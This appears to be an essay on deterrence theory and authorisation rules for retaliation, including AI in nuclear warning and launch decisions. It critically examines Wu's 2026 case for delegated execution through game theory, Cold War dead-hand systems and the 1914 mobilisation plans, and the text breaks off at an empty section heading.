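# Deciding in advance: authorisation rules for deterrence with AI

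## Deterrence, commitment and authorisation rules

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect that it will fail or bring them too much harm. A state can deter by denial, with defences good enough to defeat the attack, or by punishment, with a threat to hurt the attacker afterwards. To carry out that threat, somebody has to decide what evidence is sufficient and order a particular use of force. Leaders can leave those choices until a crisis or settle them in peacetime with an authorisation rule, a standing rule that states who or what may act, on which trigger, with which means, and who can stop it. Governments have given distant commanders orders of this kind for centuries, and software can now do part of the commanders' work. Advocates argue that fixed rules make deterrence more reliable because an enemy can no longer hope to escape retaliation by killing a leader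 or waiting for one to back down. Critics worry that such rules could start a war without any living person having decided to start it.

### Why the means to retaliate may not deter

Suppose a state vows to answer any attack on its ports by attacking the enemy's, and the enemy attacks anyway. Striking back will not rebuild the defender's ruined ports, and it may provoke another attack if the enemy has missiles left. The defender may well do better to hold fire, and an enemy who foresees this has little reason to fear the vow. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Thomas Schelling (1980) treated this as the mark of a true threat, which the threatener has no incentive to carry out either before the event or after. He reserved the word "warning" for cases where the speaker would want to act anyway, as when a householder tells a trespasser that he will call the police.

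Credibility is the degree to which an adversary believes that the threatener would carry out the threat. Suppose the adversary would gain G from attacking if there were no reply and lose L if there were one, and it believes the probability of a reply is q. It expects to gain from attacking when (1 − q)G is greater than qL, so the threat deters it when q is above G/(G + L). If the loss would be nine times the gain, a probability just over one in ten is enough.

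A defender can make up for some doubt about a threat by threatening something worse. Schelling accepted this up to a point, since nobody has to carry out a threat that works. But q tends to fall as L grows. A vow to destroy cities over a border skirmish is harder to believe than a vow to sink a ship, and scholars have long disagreed about how serious this problem is. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes one camp that thinks nuclear threats are believable for little beyond self-defence, and another that thinks states can make them believable by deliberately running risks.

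### Giving up a choice

The standard model of such contests is the game of chicken. Two drivers head straight at each other, and the one who swerves loses face. The numbers below are illustrative, and each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| A goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If A expects B to go straight, A does better to swerve, and the same holds for B. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, each with one driver swerving, and the payoffs don't determine which one occurs. If A pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window where B can see it, A can no longer swerve, so the top row of the table no longer applies. B now gets −1 by swerving or −10 by going straight, so B swerves, and A benefits from having given up the option to swerve.

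In Schelling's phrase, borrowed from accident law, A has left B with the "last clear chance" to avoid the crash. As Collins points out in *Strategic moves and commitment*, the other side must be able to observe the commitment, and the one who makes it must be unable to reverse it. The tactic also fails badly if both players try it at once. Schelling imagined two people bargaining by post who each sign a binding final offer before the other's letter arrives, so that both are bound to incompatible positions.

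The driver who throws away his steering wheel fixes what he will do whatever happens, while a state making a deterrent threat fixes how it will respond if the other side does a particular thing. Both are pre-commitments, choices made before a crisis that limit or settle what one can do during it. According to Schelling, one can pre-commit by removing the option of backing down, handing the decision to somebody who will want to go through with it, or making one's own retreat more painful. For all of these methods, he advised leaving as little room as possible for judgement in carrying out the threat, and tying it to visible deeds rather than intentions. If the line is vague, both sides will have an interest in concluding that nobody crossed it, even when somebody has.

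He also described a milder version, in which a state threatens a risk of war instead of certain war. If the risk of general war is 5% and the enemy goes ahead anyway, the state that made the threat still has a 95% chance of avoiding that war. This makes the threat easier to make, and it may still be frightening enough to deter the enemy.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for leaders to show resolve. Sinking costs means spending money up front, for example by mobilising troops, and the money is gone whether or not anyone attacks. Tying hands means arranging to face a penalty later, but only for retreating, as when a leader publicly pledges to fight and would anger voters or rivals by backing down. This penalty is known as "audience costs". In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this carries a greater risk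 of war than sinking costs.

*Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) explains why a defender would combine up-front spending with a penalty for retreat. If the threat succeeds, the defender never incurs the penalty. But some attackers will attack whatever the defender threatens, and the penalty then commits the defender to fighting when it would have preferred to concede. Actual measures do not always fit just one of these categories. Mobilisation requires spending up front, but it also improves the odds of winning and so makes fighting more attractive later. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev, 2005) includes both effects in one model and finds that bluffing is possible, unlike in Fearon's model.

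Authorisation rules are mainly a way of tying hands, but some bind a leader much more tightly than others. A leader can break a law that requires retaliation and accept the political consequences. Sawada and colleagues note that there is fairly little evidence of penalties large enough to compel a leader to act. A machine that fires on its own leaves the leader no such choice, which is why Schwartz and Horowitz compare automated launch to throwing the steering wheel out of the car.

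### Crisis stability and the leader as a target

Deterrence can also fail when the defender is willing to retaliate but no longer able to. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate after absorbing a first strike. Crisis stability, a situation in which neither side gains by striking first even when war seems near, depends heavily on it. Schelling argued that an exposed missile that could not survive an attack is useful only to the side that shoots first. Its owner therefore has reason to fire on an ambiguous warning, and the enemy, knowing this, has reason to fire even earlier. A well-hidden missile submarine would survive an attack, so its owner can afford to wait. Schelling even suggested that each side should be glad if the other's submarines were safe, because an enemy who does not fear losing its deterrent has less reason to hurry.

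Weapons that survive an attack are useless if no one can order their use. A decapitation strike is meant to kill or cut off an enemy's leaders so that retaliation fails or is delayed. It is attractive largely because few people may give the order to retaliate. In Schelling's simplified missile duel, an attacker might need two or three times as many missiles as a defender with a small force to strike without fear of a reply, and ten times as many as a defender with a large one. Building more missiles therefore protects a state against having its missiles destroyed, but it does not add people who may order their use or links that carry the order. If one hit on a bunker could prevent the whole arsenal from being used, the bunker is a tempting target in a crisis.

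An authorisation rule can reduce that temptation by letting a response go ahead without the leader. Shaoyuan Wu, who argued for such rules in 2026, uses the term "decapitation irrelevance" for the condition in which killing the leaders does not meaningfully change expected retaliation.

### Always and never

A command system for dangerous weapons must meet two conflicting demands. The weapons must always work when the proper authority orders it, even after a surprise attack, and they must never work otherwise, whether by accident or through an officer acting alone. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, call this the always/never dilemma and add a third demand, civilian control, which is stricter for nuclear weapons than for any others. Measures that serve one demand tend to harm another. For example, a coded lock on a warhead helps prevent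 unauthorised use, but it also blocks authorised use if the only person with the code is dead.

The two demands also differ in how often events test them. Suppose a program checks its trigger once a minute and wrongly finds it met once in a million checks, with each error independent of the last. Over ten years it makes about 5.3 million checks, so it should produce about five false activations, which are responses set off when the event they were meant to answer has not happened. There may be one real attack in that time, or none. An error rate that is very low for a single decision can therefore be far too high for a program that keeps checking for years.

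### The parts of an authorisation rule

Rules with very different effects can sound alike in summary ("retaliation is automatic if the leader dies"), so it helps to break each one into its parts. The example in the right-hand column is invented.

| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The condition that must hold before a response may begin | Missiles have struck a listed base and the capital has been silent for twenty minutes |
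| Evidence required | What counts as knowing that the condition holds | Agreement between radar and ground sensors, plus failed calls on two separate channels |
| Holder of authority | Who or what may start the response | The commander of the missile brigade, with the deputy's consent |
| Permitted action | Which weapons, against which targets | Conventional missiles against the launch sites |
| Veto | Who can stop the response after the trigger, and until when | The president or a lawful successor, up to launch |
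| Expiry | When the authority lapses | On restored contact with the capital, or after three days |

Feaver and Geers list the questions that make these entries hard to fill in, including how far down the chain of command authority should go and how much latitude its holder should have. Planners can only dimly foresee the situations in which the rule will apply, so a rigid rule may fit them badly, but wide discretion over nuclear weapons is also unattractive. The chapter's title comes from a 1950s American instruction that let commanders use nuclear weapons when there was clearly no time for a presidential decision. The officer on the spot would have had to judge whether the lack of time was clear enough.

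The action a rule permits matters as much as the condition that triggers it. Feaver and Geers find the case for advance authority much stronger for defensive weapons, because an interceptor is useful only for a very short time and firing one by mistake may do less harm than mistakenly firing an offensive missile. It is easy to write a rule that says when the authority expires, but returning that authority up the chain of command during a fast-moving crisis is hard.

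An authorisation rule can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, but publishing the exact sensors and waiting times would show the enemy what to jam.

### One attack under four arrangements

This section uses one imagined case, in which state B fires forty missiles at state A's air bases and missile launchers. A's radar detects them eight minutes before impact. The capital may be out of contact, and the radar may be wrong.

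*The leader decides at the time.* The warning centre calls the president, who has a few minutes to hear the evidence, ask what else could explain it, and choose. She can wait for the first impact, or decide that the attack is too small to justify a wider war. This freedom may save both countries if the radar is wrong. But B may be counting on it, since B can hope that she hesitates or aim one of its forty missiles at her. Legal succession offers limited help if she is killed. Feaver and Geers doubt that more than a handful of the officials in the American line of succession would be ready to manage a nuclear war at a moment's notice.

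*Officers follow a standing procedure but need an order.* On confirmation from a second sensor, crews disperse the launchers, load targets and present the president with one prepared option. This saves minutes and may save weapons. It can also show resolve. Sawada and colleagues cite the American DEFCON scale of alert levels, which ties costly, visible preparations to the level of threat and leaves the decision to fight open. But if B's decapitation strike leaves nobody to give the order, the loaded launchers go unused and the strike succeeds.

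*Officers hold pre-delegated authority.* Before a crisis, pre-delegation gives subordinates authority to use force under stated conditions without a further order. Here the brigade commander waits through the twenty minutes of silence, checks the ground sensors and, with the deputy's consent, may fire. The launch is lawful because the president's earlier instruction stands in for the order she would presumably have given, and she can take back control if the line is restored. A person still checks the evidence, and a false radar picture without explosions on the ground would not meet the trigger.

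This arrangement requires trust in the commander. For it to work after the capital is destroyed, the commander must already hold everything needed to launch, and Feaver and Geers conclude that such a commander could make an unauthorised launch look authorised to everyone further down the chain. Officers under fire may also feel that they must use their weapons or lose them. And B may still hope that this particular colonel will decline to launch when the war is half lost.

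*A machine executes once the trigger is met.* Software reads the sensors, tests the conditions and sends the launch command. The leader chose the response months earlier. This is delegated execution, in which people or machines carry out a response authorised in advance, without a new decision by the leader. Schwartz and Horowitz base their argument about credibility on this: a program takes the consequences of nuclear war into account only if somebody has written them into it, so B can't count on it to hold back. B also can't count on anyone to question a faulty radar reading before the launch, or to correct for anything else the drafters failed to foresee.

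A system has a human in the loop if a person must approve each action, and a human on the loop if it acts unless a person intervenes. The arrangements that require an order from the president keep a human in the loop. So does pre-delegation, though the human is an officer rather than the elected leader. The machine has a human on the loop if somebody holds a veto and has time to use it, and otherwise has no human in either role. Some designs are mixed, such as the Soviet Perimeter system, which by most accounts used sensors to detect an attack and then passed launch authority to officers.

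A veto lowers the chance of false activation, but it also restores some of the doubt that the machine was meant to remove. By Schelling's reasoning, any loophole visible to the other side weakens the commitment, and a person who can stop the machine is such a loophole. B may try to frighten that person, or may assume that he will press the stop button in the last minute. How much a veto weakens the commitment depends on who holds it, how long it lasts, and whether silence counts as consent.

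### Where AI enters

AI can be used at three stages, from detecting an attack to responding to it. At the warning stage, software sorts through satellite and radar data and reports that an attack is under way. At the advice stage, it models scenarios and recommends a response to whoever holds authority. At the execution stage, it starts or guides the response. Even if a country requires a human to authorise a launch, that person may depend on AI for nearly all their information about the attack.

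The kind of software matters a good deal. Rule-based automation follows if/then conditions that engineers wrote down, so a reviewer can compare the code with the authorisation rule line by line. A machine learning model's behaviour comes from patterns in its training data. It may report that a new radar trace is a 94 per cent match with a missile launch, and nobody can point to the line of code that produced the figure. Schwartz and Horowitz expect this opacity to lead to errors that would be less likely in a hard-coded system. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) adds a difficulty specific to nuclear warning, which is that developers would have to train models on simulated nuclear attacks because there is no large record of real ones. The authorisation rule requires an attack, but such a model would test only for resemblance to a simulated one.

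The two kinds can also work in series, and then the weaker link is easy to overlook. A simple, well-tested launch program may wait for the input "attack confirmed" while a learned model supplies that input. Somebody has to decide how confident the model must be, say 94 or 99 per cent, before an attack counts as "confirmed". Lowering that threshold makes a launch more likely if the attack is real ("always"), while raising it makes a mistaken launch less likely ("never"). The threshold is therefore part of the evidence requirement and ought to appear in the rule. Requiring an officer to approve the launch gives some protection, but less if the officer tends to accept the machine's output without enough checking (automation bias).

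AI may still be useful for warning. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, argues that better information about an adversary's capabilities and intentions would help deterrence, provided the algorithms are reliable. Horowitz thinks the danger depends mostly on how confident a state is in its second-strike capability, because a more confident state is less likely to accept risky uses of AI for the sake of speed.

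Execution raises a further problem, which Lonergan describes as one of reassurance. A deterrent threat has to persuade the adversary both that it will suffer if it attacks and that it will not suffer if it refrains. Autonomy may strengthen the first belief but weaken the second, particularly if nobody can call the response back or the adversary cannot tell whether anybody can. In the earlier algebra, let r be the chance that A's system strikes B during the crisis although B has done nothing. Restraint then carries an expected loss of rL, and the level of belief needed to deter B rises from G/(G + L) to (G + rL)/(G + L). If the loss is nine times the gain and r is one in twenty, that level rises from 10 per cent to 14.5 per cent. A machine that makes retaliation nearly certain still meets this threshold easily. But if B thinks A's system is about as likely to fire without an attack as after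 one, B does better by attacking, however severe the retaliation.

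## The argument for fixing the rules of retaliation before a crisis

*When Decapitation No Longer Matters* (Wu, 2026) argues that a state can take away an enemy's main reason for striking first if it sets its rules for retaliation in peacetime and leaves machines to carry out the retaliation. Wu's own centre, part of a company called EPINOVA, published the article in January 2026. Wu calls the argument "structural rather than empirical" and does not test it on any war or crisis, so its value depends on whether each step follows from the one before. The argument can be tested against Iran's retaliation in 2026, after the killing of its leadership.

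### The steps of the argument

Wu writes mainly about pre-emption, which means attacking because the other side seems about to attack. A preventive war responds to a slower danger, such as a rival's growing power, and leaves more time for politics. Wu thinks his argument applies to both but is strongest for pre-emption, where the attacker has only a short time to stop retaliation.

He starts from the claim that striking first is rational only if it makes retaliation less likely or smaller. An attacker that destroys many targets and then suffers just as much in return gains nothing by going first.

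Attackers usually aim a first strike at several kinds of target, and Wu interprets each as a way to reduce retaliation by influencing the people who would order it. Destroying air bases may convince them that fighting on is futile. Bombing power stations may turn their own public against them, and cutting communications separates them from their forces. These methods all depend on what Wu calls a decision bottleneck, a small group whose approval the state needs before it can retaliate. Killing that group is the most direct way to exploit the bottleneck.

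Delegated execution removes the bottleneck, because if peacetime rules have already authorised the response, the surviving forces can carry it out without hearing from anyone in the capital. Wu argues that the other targets then lose their value too. Leaving the population without heat and light cannot make a government hold back a response that it no longer controls. Cutting communications does not stop units whose orders assume that communications will fail, and damage to railways takes effect too slowly to matter.

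The result is decapitation irrelevance, which Wu treats as a threshold. It is met if the attacker still expects retaliation with high confidence, even if killing the leader would delay the response or make it clumsier.

He concludes that crisis stability depends more on the design of the rules than on restraint during the crisis. An enemy that cannot change the outcome by killing, frightening or persuading a leader has no reason to hurry. He therefore wants political control to be exercised through the design of the rules, and he calls it a fallacy to believe that a human who can intervene provides reliable "insurance" against error.

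Wu limits the argument in four ways. The state must have enough retaliatory power to matter to an attacker. It must be able to build procedures that work without one leader's approval at the time. The attacker must be unable to verify that it has destroyed everything that could hit back. The argument also concerns only whether striking first reduces the attacker's risk. Wu does not claim that war becomes unthinkable or propose a design for any particular system.

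### Decision, execution and veto

The article relies heavily on a distinction between deciding and executing. Political leaders decide beforehand, by setting thresholds and conditions, and the machine executes once the conditions hold, so on this view AI never chooses war. Wu adds that Cold War forces already relied on standing orders and automated procedures, so AI would formalise an old practice.

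The distinction leaves out the judgement, during the crisis, of whether the conditions have been met. If the only evidence of an attack on the capital is dead phone lines and one ambiguous seismic reading, a program that classifies this as an attack makes a judgement that no leader made in peacetime, although a leader did choose to rely on the program.

Wu places delegated systems on a continuum. At one end, humans keep a veto throughout and must confirm the response in real time. At the other, the response goes ahead once events cross the threshold, whatever the leaders do. Hybrid systems fall in between, and some would delegate execution only after verified decapitation, a catastrophic loss of communications or a confirmed strategic attack. Wu says his argument does not require any particular point on the continuum, only that retaliation no longer depends on whether a human is alive and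 available.

The form of the veto does, however, change what an attacker gains by killing the leader. Suppose a president must approve retaliation, would do so 60 per cent of the time, and cannot be replaced. Killing her reduces the chance of retaliation from 60 per cent to zero. Now suppose retaliation goes ahead unless she stops it, which she would do 40 per cent of the time. The chance is still 60 per cent while she lives, but killing her makes retaliation certain. Under this second rule, her death would be worse than useless to the attacker, who would do better to keep her alive and press her to use the veto. The pressure on leaders that Wu hopes to end would therefore continue.

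### A first-strike calculation

A simple inequality helps to show which parts of the argument hold. It is illustrative and does not come from Wu, and its letters have new meanings here. An attacker that strikes first expects to lose r(1 − d)C. In this expression r is the chance that retaliation goes ahead, d is the share of it that the first strike destroys, and C is the cost of suffering it in full. An attacker that waits expects to lose qL, where q is the chance, as the attacker sees it, that the other side will hit first, and L is the loss if that happens. Leaving aside anything either side might win in the war, the attacker strikes first when

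r(1 − d)C < qL.

The table sets both C and L at 100.

| Situation | r | d | q | Expected loss from striking | Expected loss from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leader's death would probably stop retaliation | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 10 | 20 | Strike |
| A standing rule makes retaliation likely | 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 | 90 | 20 | Wait |
| Retaliation is certain, but the strike destroys most of the weapons | 1 | 0.85 | 0.2 | 15 | 20 | Strike |
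| Retaliation is likely, but the attacker expects to be hit anyway | 0.9 | 0 | 0.95 | 90 | 95 | Strike |

The top two rows reproduce Wu's case. When the leader's death no longer stops retaliation, r rises from 0.1 to 0.9 and the attacker does better by waiting.

In the third row the leader is irrelevant, yet striking first still removes 85 per cent of the retaliation, because missiles destroyed in their silos cannot be launched, whoever would have given the order. This contradicts Wu's claim that damage to other targets helps an attacker only by affecting a decision-maker.

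The bottom row concerns a comparison that Wu's first premise leaves out. He asks whether striking first reduces retaliation, which amounts to comparing a first strike with peace. But a government that expects an attack within hours is comparing a first strike with being hit first, and by Wu's own definition that is the government most likely to pre-empt. *Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare* (Johnson, 2024) recounts that Glenn Snyder, a founder of deterrence theory, listed several ways in which holding back from a first strike could become more harmful during a conflict, including starting to lose a limited conventional war and suffering a limited nuclear strike. Either could raise q without changing the enemy's system of retaliation.

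The inequality also shows that decapitation irrelevance does not deter by itself. If a state would retaliate only one time in ten whether its president were alive or dead, killing the president would be irrelevant in Wu's sense, but the low chance of retaliation would still invite attack. Deterrence depends mainly on his requirement that the attacker expect retaliation with high confidence.

An authorisation rule can affect q as well as r, and may raise or lower q. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, grant that the Soviet Perimeter system could in theory have given leaders more time to think. Leaders who knew that retaliation would follow even if they died would have less need to launch on a doubtful warning. An adversary that understood this could worry less about a hasty launch, and q would fall. But if the adversary thought a faulty sensor might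 set the system off, it would have another reason to expect being hit first, and q would rise. An adversary may also suspect that a government with guaranteed retaliation will take more risks.

Depp and Scharre put more weight on the danger of an accident. Wu's conclusion lists their article among analyses that attribute stability to commitments that leave no room for discretion during a crisis, but they argue nearly the opposite. They write that "dead hand" systems, which would launch after the leaders' deaths, could be "dangerous and destabilizing", and want the United States to renounce them explicitly. But they think other uses of AI could strengthen deterrence, for instance by improving early warning or helping retaliatory forces survive.

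### Attacking the weapons instead of the leaders

Wu himself raises the objection that an attacker could go after the execution system. The AI depends on hardware, power, data links and weapons to launch, and if an attacker can destroy enough of these, it doesn't matter who holds authority. Wu accepts this in principle but replies that attackers rarely know enough to rely on it. The systems are dispersed and have backups, and an attacker can't easily confirm during a war that no working launcher is left. In his account, killing the leadership used to make up for this uncertainty, because an attacker that had missed some weapons could still hope that nobody would order their use.

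The calculation supports that part of the reply. Suppose a first strike would destroy 60 per cent of the retaliatory force, with q still at 0.2. If the leader's death also cuts the chance of retaliation to 0.4, the attacker expects to lose 16 by striking and 20 by waiting, so it strikes. If a standing rule keeps retaliation certain, the attacker expects to lose 40 by striking, so it waits. In this middle range, a rule can prevent an attack that would otherwise look worthwhile.

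Uncertainty can also hold an attacker back. Planners might think there is a 70 per cent chance of destroying 95 per cent of the force, but a 30 per cent chance of destroying only 40 per cent of it. On average 21.5 per cent of the force survives, so with retaliation certain they expect to lose 21.5 by striking, and at q = 0.2 they wait. If q rises to 0.25, they strike, although they know no more than before about the surviving weapons. An attacker that expects to be hit therefore needs only a better prospect from striking than from waiting, although Wu writes as if it needed near-complete and verifiable success.

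How large d might become depends partly on AI, since attackers can use it too. Horowitz describes how drones and software might follow mobile missile launchers almost in real time, and how sensors in narrow sea passages might warn of passing missile submarines. He also explains why a strike might still fail. Somebody has to pass a launcher's location to a weapon, and the launcher may move before the weapon arrives. An attacker would have to hit every launcher at about the same time, across a large country whose forces were trying to hide. Small underwater drones have limited power and communicate poorly, so following a submarine continuously remains hard. Horowitz considers the outcome unclear. Even so, a government that merely fears such tracking may feel pressure to strike before it loses its weapons.

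### Pressure for low or vague triggers

Wu argues that critics who say automated retaliation lowers the threshold for war confuse the speed of a response with the likelihood of starting one. Since nobody can easily interrupt the response once it begins, its designers have strong reasons to choose narrow, explicit and conservative triggers. They would leave out ambiguous signals and minor incidents, which would make crossing the threshold less likely, though the consequences of crossing it would be worse.

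This is plausible for designers whose weapons would survive an attack. Designers of a vulnerable force face the pressure Schelling described to fire on an ambiguous warning. Horowitz expects faster conventional warfare to have a similar effect. Governments that fear losing a war before they can make a reasoned decision have an incentive to adopt pre-delegation or launch on warning (firing when sensors report an attack, before anything has landed). Wu's designers would have to resist this pressure every time the enemy acquired a faster missile.

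A high threshold also tempts the defender to broaden the rule. If the rule covers only a nuclear strike on the capital, an enemy can blind the warning satellites or cripple the power grid without triggering it. The defender may then add those acts, or a phrase such as "an attack on vital interests". A broad phrase might deter an enemy slightly more, but it leaves the person or AI system applying the rule with the hard judgement of which attacks qualify.

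Even an explicit trigger can depend on facts that intelligence services often get wrong. *Is It a Nuke?* (Acton, 2020) examines how states misjudge, before launch, whether an enemy's weapons carry nuclear warheads. In 1962 the Soviet Union sent about eighty coastal defence missiles and their nuclear warheads to Cuba. American intelligence saw the missiles but thought they were conventional, so the military seriously underestimated the island's defences when it planned an invasion. In 1973 Washington made the opposite mistake, believing that Soviet nuclear warheads were on their way to Egypt. This helped prompt an American nuclear alert, which may have prompted a Soviet one. Under a rule triggered by preparations for a nuclear attack, the first error could have delayed a response and the second could have started one. A rule that waits for a nuclear explosion avoids this particular problem.

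Wu cites Acton twice to support the claim that pre-commitment is stabilising, but Acton does not argue this in the summary of his findings. There he warns about misidentified weapons and recommends that states declare which of their missiles and aircraft carry nuclear warheads, and that planners assume both sides may misread each other's forces.

An adversary must also understand a trigger in the same way as the state that sets it. Wu says stability would rest on the credibility, transparency and "mutual recognition" of thresholds. Zatsepina (2025), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, doubts that nuclear states share enough assumptions to recognise each other's thresholds. Russian doctrine, for example, uses "strategic deterrence" for a continuous effort in peace and war that combines nuclear weapons with precision conventional weapons and information operations. Western governments tend to mean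 something narrower. Zatsepina argues that AI systems built on such different ideas may misread each other's signals even when they work as intended. AI could help stability under conditions such as transparent algorithms, agreed protocols and mutual trust, but she thinks states seldom meet them. Her argument is conceptual and rests on Russian documents and statements, so it shows how misreading could occur but not how often.

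### More conflict below the threshold

If a state makes its threshold for major retaliation rigid and known, its rivals may do more of whatever falls short of it. Wu himself expects more economic pressure, cyber interference, and legal and propaganda contests, often called grey-zone activity. He regards this as a form of containment, because rivals would be shifting their competition to actions they can still reverse.

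Johnson's 2024 article, which Wu also cites in support of pre-commitment, challenges this kind of reasoning. It examines the stability–instability paradox, Snyder's idea that two states able to destroy each other with nuclear weapons may feel freer to fight small wars. One interpretation holds that fear of nuclear war puts a dependable cap on these conflicts, and Wu's containment depends on that cap. Johnson calls the cap illusory. He prefers an interpretation in which every low-level clash carries some risk of getting out of hand, and states may exploit that risk to win concessions.

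Johnson supports his view with two fictional scenarios about Taiwan. In one, a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an uncrewed Chinese vessel and sinks it at 6:30 a.m. The AI programs that advise American and Chinese leaders each treat the other side's precautions as preparations for an attack. By 7:50, Chinese leaders have authorised a conventional strike that their program recommended. Five minutes later, the American program recommends a limited nuclear response, and millions die in the exchange that follows.

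Johnson offers the stories as illustrations, not predictions. In this one, the leaders themselves approve the strikes, so it does not illustrate delegated execution. Wu could even cite it as an example of the panic and improvisation he wants to remove from crises.

The second scenario is harder for him. An American bomber makes a limited conventional raid on a Chinese naval base that hosts missile submarines. Beijing interprets the raid as an attempt to destroy its nuclear deterrent, strikes American bases and detonates a nuclear device high above the sea near Hawaii, hoping to signal restraint. The Americans thought their raid was well below the nuclear threshold. If China had listed an attack on that base as a trigger for automatic retaliation, the raid would have set off the whole response before either side discovered the misunderstanding.

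### Losing the chance to bargain

Leaders who can still choose whether to retaliate can also negotiate. Wu sees this as partly a defect, because an enemy that believes it can negotiate the outcome has a reason to bluff, threaten and escalate. Fixed retaliation would make such brinkmanship pointless and move the bargaining to peacetime, when governments could discuss where the thresholds for retaliation should lie.

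Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, gives arguments on both sides. He draws on Schelling's image of a "little black box" that starts a war by itself if the enemy does a specified thing. The more automatic the box, the less an enemy gains by testing its owner's nerve. The box may also make it easier for the enemy to retreat, because staying clear of a machine that nobody can argue with may hurt its reputation less than giving way to another leader's threat.

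Johnson notes, however, that once such a device is active, its fixed goals replace human choices about whether to escalate. An enemy might also disable it before launch through a cyber attack or corrupted data, or someone might fake an attack to trick it into firing. He reports a consensus among nuclear-armed states, at the time he wrote, that the danger of an accidental exchange outweighs any benefit from automating retaliatory launch.

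Bargaining is most valuable after a mistake. Suppose an officer in state B fires a missile without permission and destroys a base in state A. B's president calls immediately, explains what happened, arrests the officer and offers to pay for the damage. A leader with discretion could accept the offer or limit retaliation to a single strike. A fully automatic rule would retaliate regardless of the call. Drafters could write an exception for unauthorised launches, but an enemy could then claim that exception after a deliberate attack. Wu can accept this drawback without contradicting himself, since he regards openness to last-minute persuasion as dangerous. But he then has to show that bluffing and intimidation cause more wars than apologies and second thoughts prevent, and his article gives no evidence on this.

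### The mobilisation plans of 1914

Wu argues that irreversibility produces clarity, because an enemy that can predict the consequences of an act will avoid it. The outbreak of the First World War is a hard case for this claim. By 1914 the great powers of continental Europe had detailed plans for calling up reservists and sending them to the frontiers by train. The plans were not automatic, since a ruler had to sign the order. But once the trains were running, staffs found it very difficult to stop or redirect them, and a country that halted halfway risked being caught in confusion.

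Germany had the least time to wait. Its generals expected to fight France and Russia together and planned to defeat France before Russia could deploy its full strength. The plan required an advance through Belgium almost as soon as mobilisation began. Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July 1914. Germany demanded that it stop, and declared war on Russia on 1 August.

That same day Kaiser Wilhelm II received a report suggesting that Britain might keep France out of the war, and he wanted to send the whole army east against Russia. His chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told him that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. The year before, the staff had stopped maintaining its separate plan for an eastern campaign. The report from London was based on a misunderstanding, and the advance in the west went ahead. A German railway general, Hermann von Staab, later published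 a book arguing that the trains could have made the switch. If he was right, the westward advance seemed irreversible partly because the staff had not prepared an alternative.

Historians disagree about how much the plans mattered. A. J. P. Taylor, in *War by Timetable* (1969), argued that railway schedules drew statesmen into a war they had not intended. Marc Trachtenberg, in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990), replied that political leaders ordered general mobilisation knowing that it would very probably lead to war. Fritz Fischer had argued in the 1960s that Germany's leaders were pursuing expansion and accepted the risk of a general war. On his account, the timetables were more a tool of policy than a cause.

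Each account creates a different difficulty for Wu. If Taylor was right, irreversible plans helped to bring about a war that the governments holding them did not want. If Trachtenberg was right, the leaders understood the consequences fairly well and went ahead anyway. Fischer's account makes 1914 a poor test, since a state willing to accept a general war is hard to deter under any rule. In the inequality, q was high. The German staff thought that each day of Russian mobilisation made Germany's position worse, so waiting looked more dangerous to them than a war whose costs they could partly foresee.

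Wu can reasonably answer that the plans of 1914 were largely secret, whereas he wants thresholds that both sides recognise. Those plans were also for attacking first in response to an enemy's preparations, while he proposes retaliation for a grave attack. The comparison therefore counts most against rules with early triggers. A rule triggered by an enemy's alert or the movement of its launchers would recreate the conditions of July 1914, with less time to reconsider.

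### Which states would adopt such rules

Wu asks how delegated retaliation would affect an attacker's reasoning, while Horowitz's point about second-strike confidence bears on which governments would risk adopting it. He thinks such confidence may be one reason senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for putting AI at the core of nuclear operations. Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear-armed submarines and bombers is consistent with this explanation, since Russia sees itself as weaker than the United States in conventional forces and may rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a conflict. North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, which may regard their arsenals as highly vulnerable, could find automation even more tempting.

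Horowitz describes this as an empirical question that the coming years will help to answer, but he gives reasons to expect restraint. Leaders usually want to avoid limiting their own choices about escalation, and armed forces want full control over their most destructive weapons. Autocrats may reason differently, because they often distrust their own soldiers, and an algorithm that puts fewer people between the ruler and the weapon leaves fewer who could disobey. A ruler might therefore adopt delegated execution mainly to guard against mutiny, and set its triggers with that in mind.

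If Horowitz is right, the states most drawn to automatic retaliation are those it helps least. With q at 0.2 and C and L equal, a state that would lose a tenth of its force in a first strike deters the attacker as long as the chance of retaliation is above about 22 per cent. A few reliable officers and a clear line of succession might achieve that. If a first strike would destroy half the force, the chance has to exceed 40 per cent, and at three-quarters it has to exceed 80 per cent. A standing rule could help these states considerably. If the strike would destroy more than four-fifths of the force, even certain retaliation is too small to deter, and the rule only adds the danger of false activation. Depp and Scharre accordingly advise the United States to answer new threats by strengthening its second-strike forces instead of building a dead hand.

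For now, the United States does not seem to be moving in Wu's direction. Two years after their article, Scharre and Depp told War on the Rocks, an online national security magazine, that nuclear operations were a lower priority in the Pentagon's adoption of AI than planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Horowitz wants nuclear states to agree to keep a human in the loop for any launch. He warns that governments worried about decapitation may be the least willing to sign, because they may think the advantages of an automatic trigger outweigh its risks.

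## Cold War orders for a nuclear reply without the leader

Wu presents delegated retaliation as an extension of Cold War practice, and governments did try several versions. The United States gave a few senior commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, to get a launch order to its missiles after communication from Moscow had stopped. British prime ministers leave a sealed letter for the captain of each missile submarine. Each arrangement made killing the leader less useful, but it could deter only an attacker who knew about it, and governments kept much of this secret.

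### American orders to senior commanders

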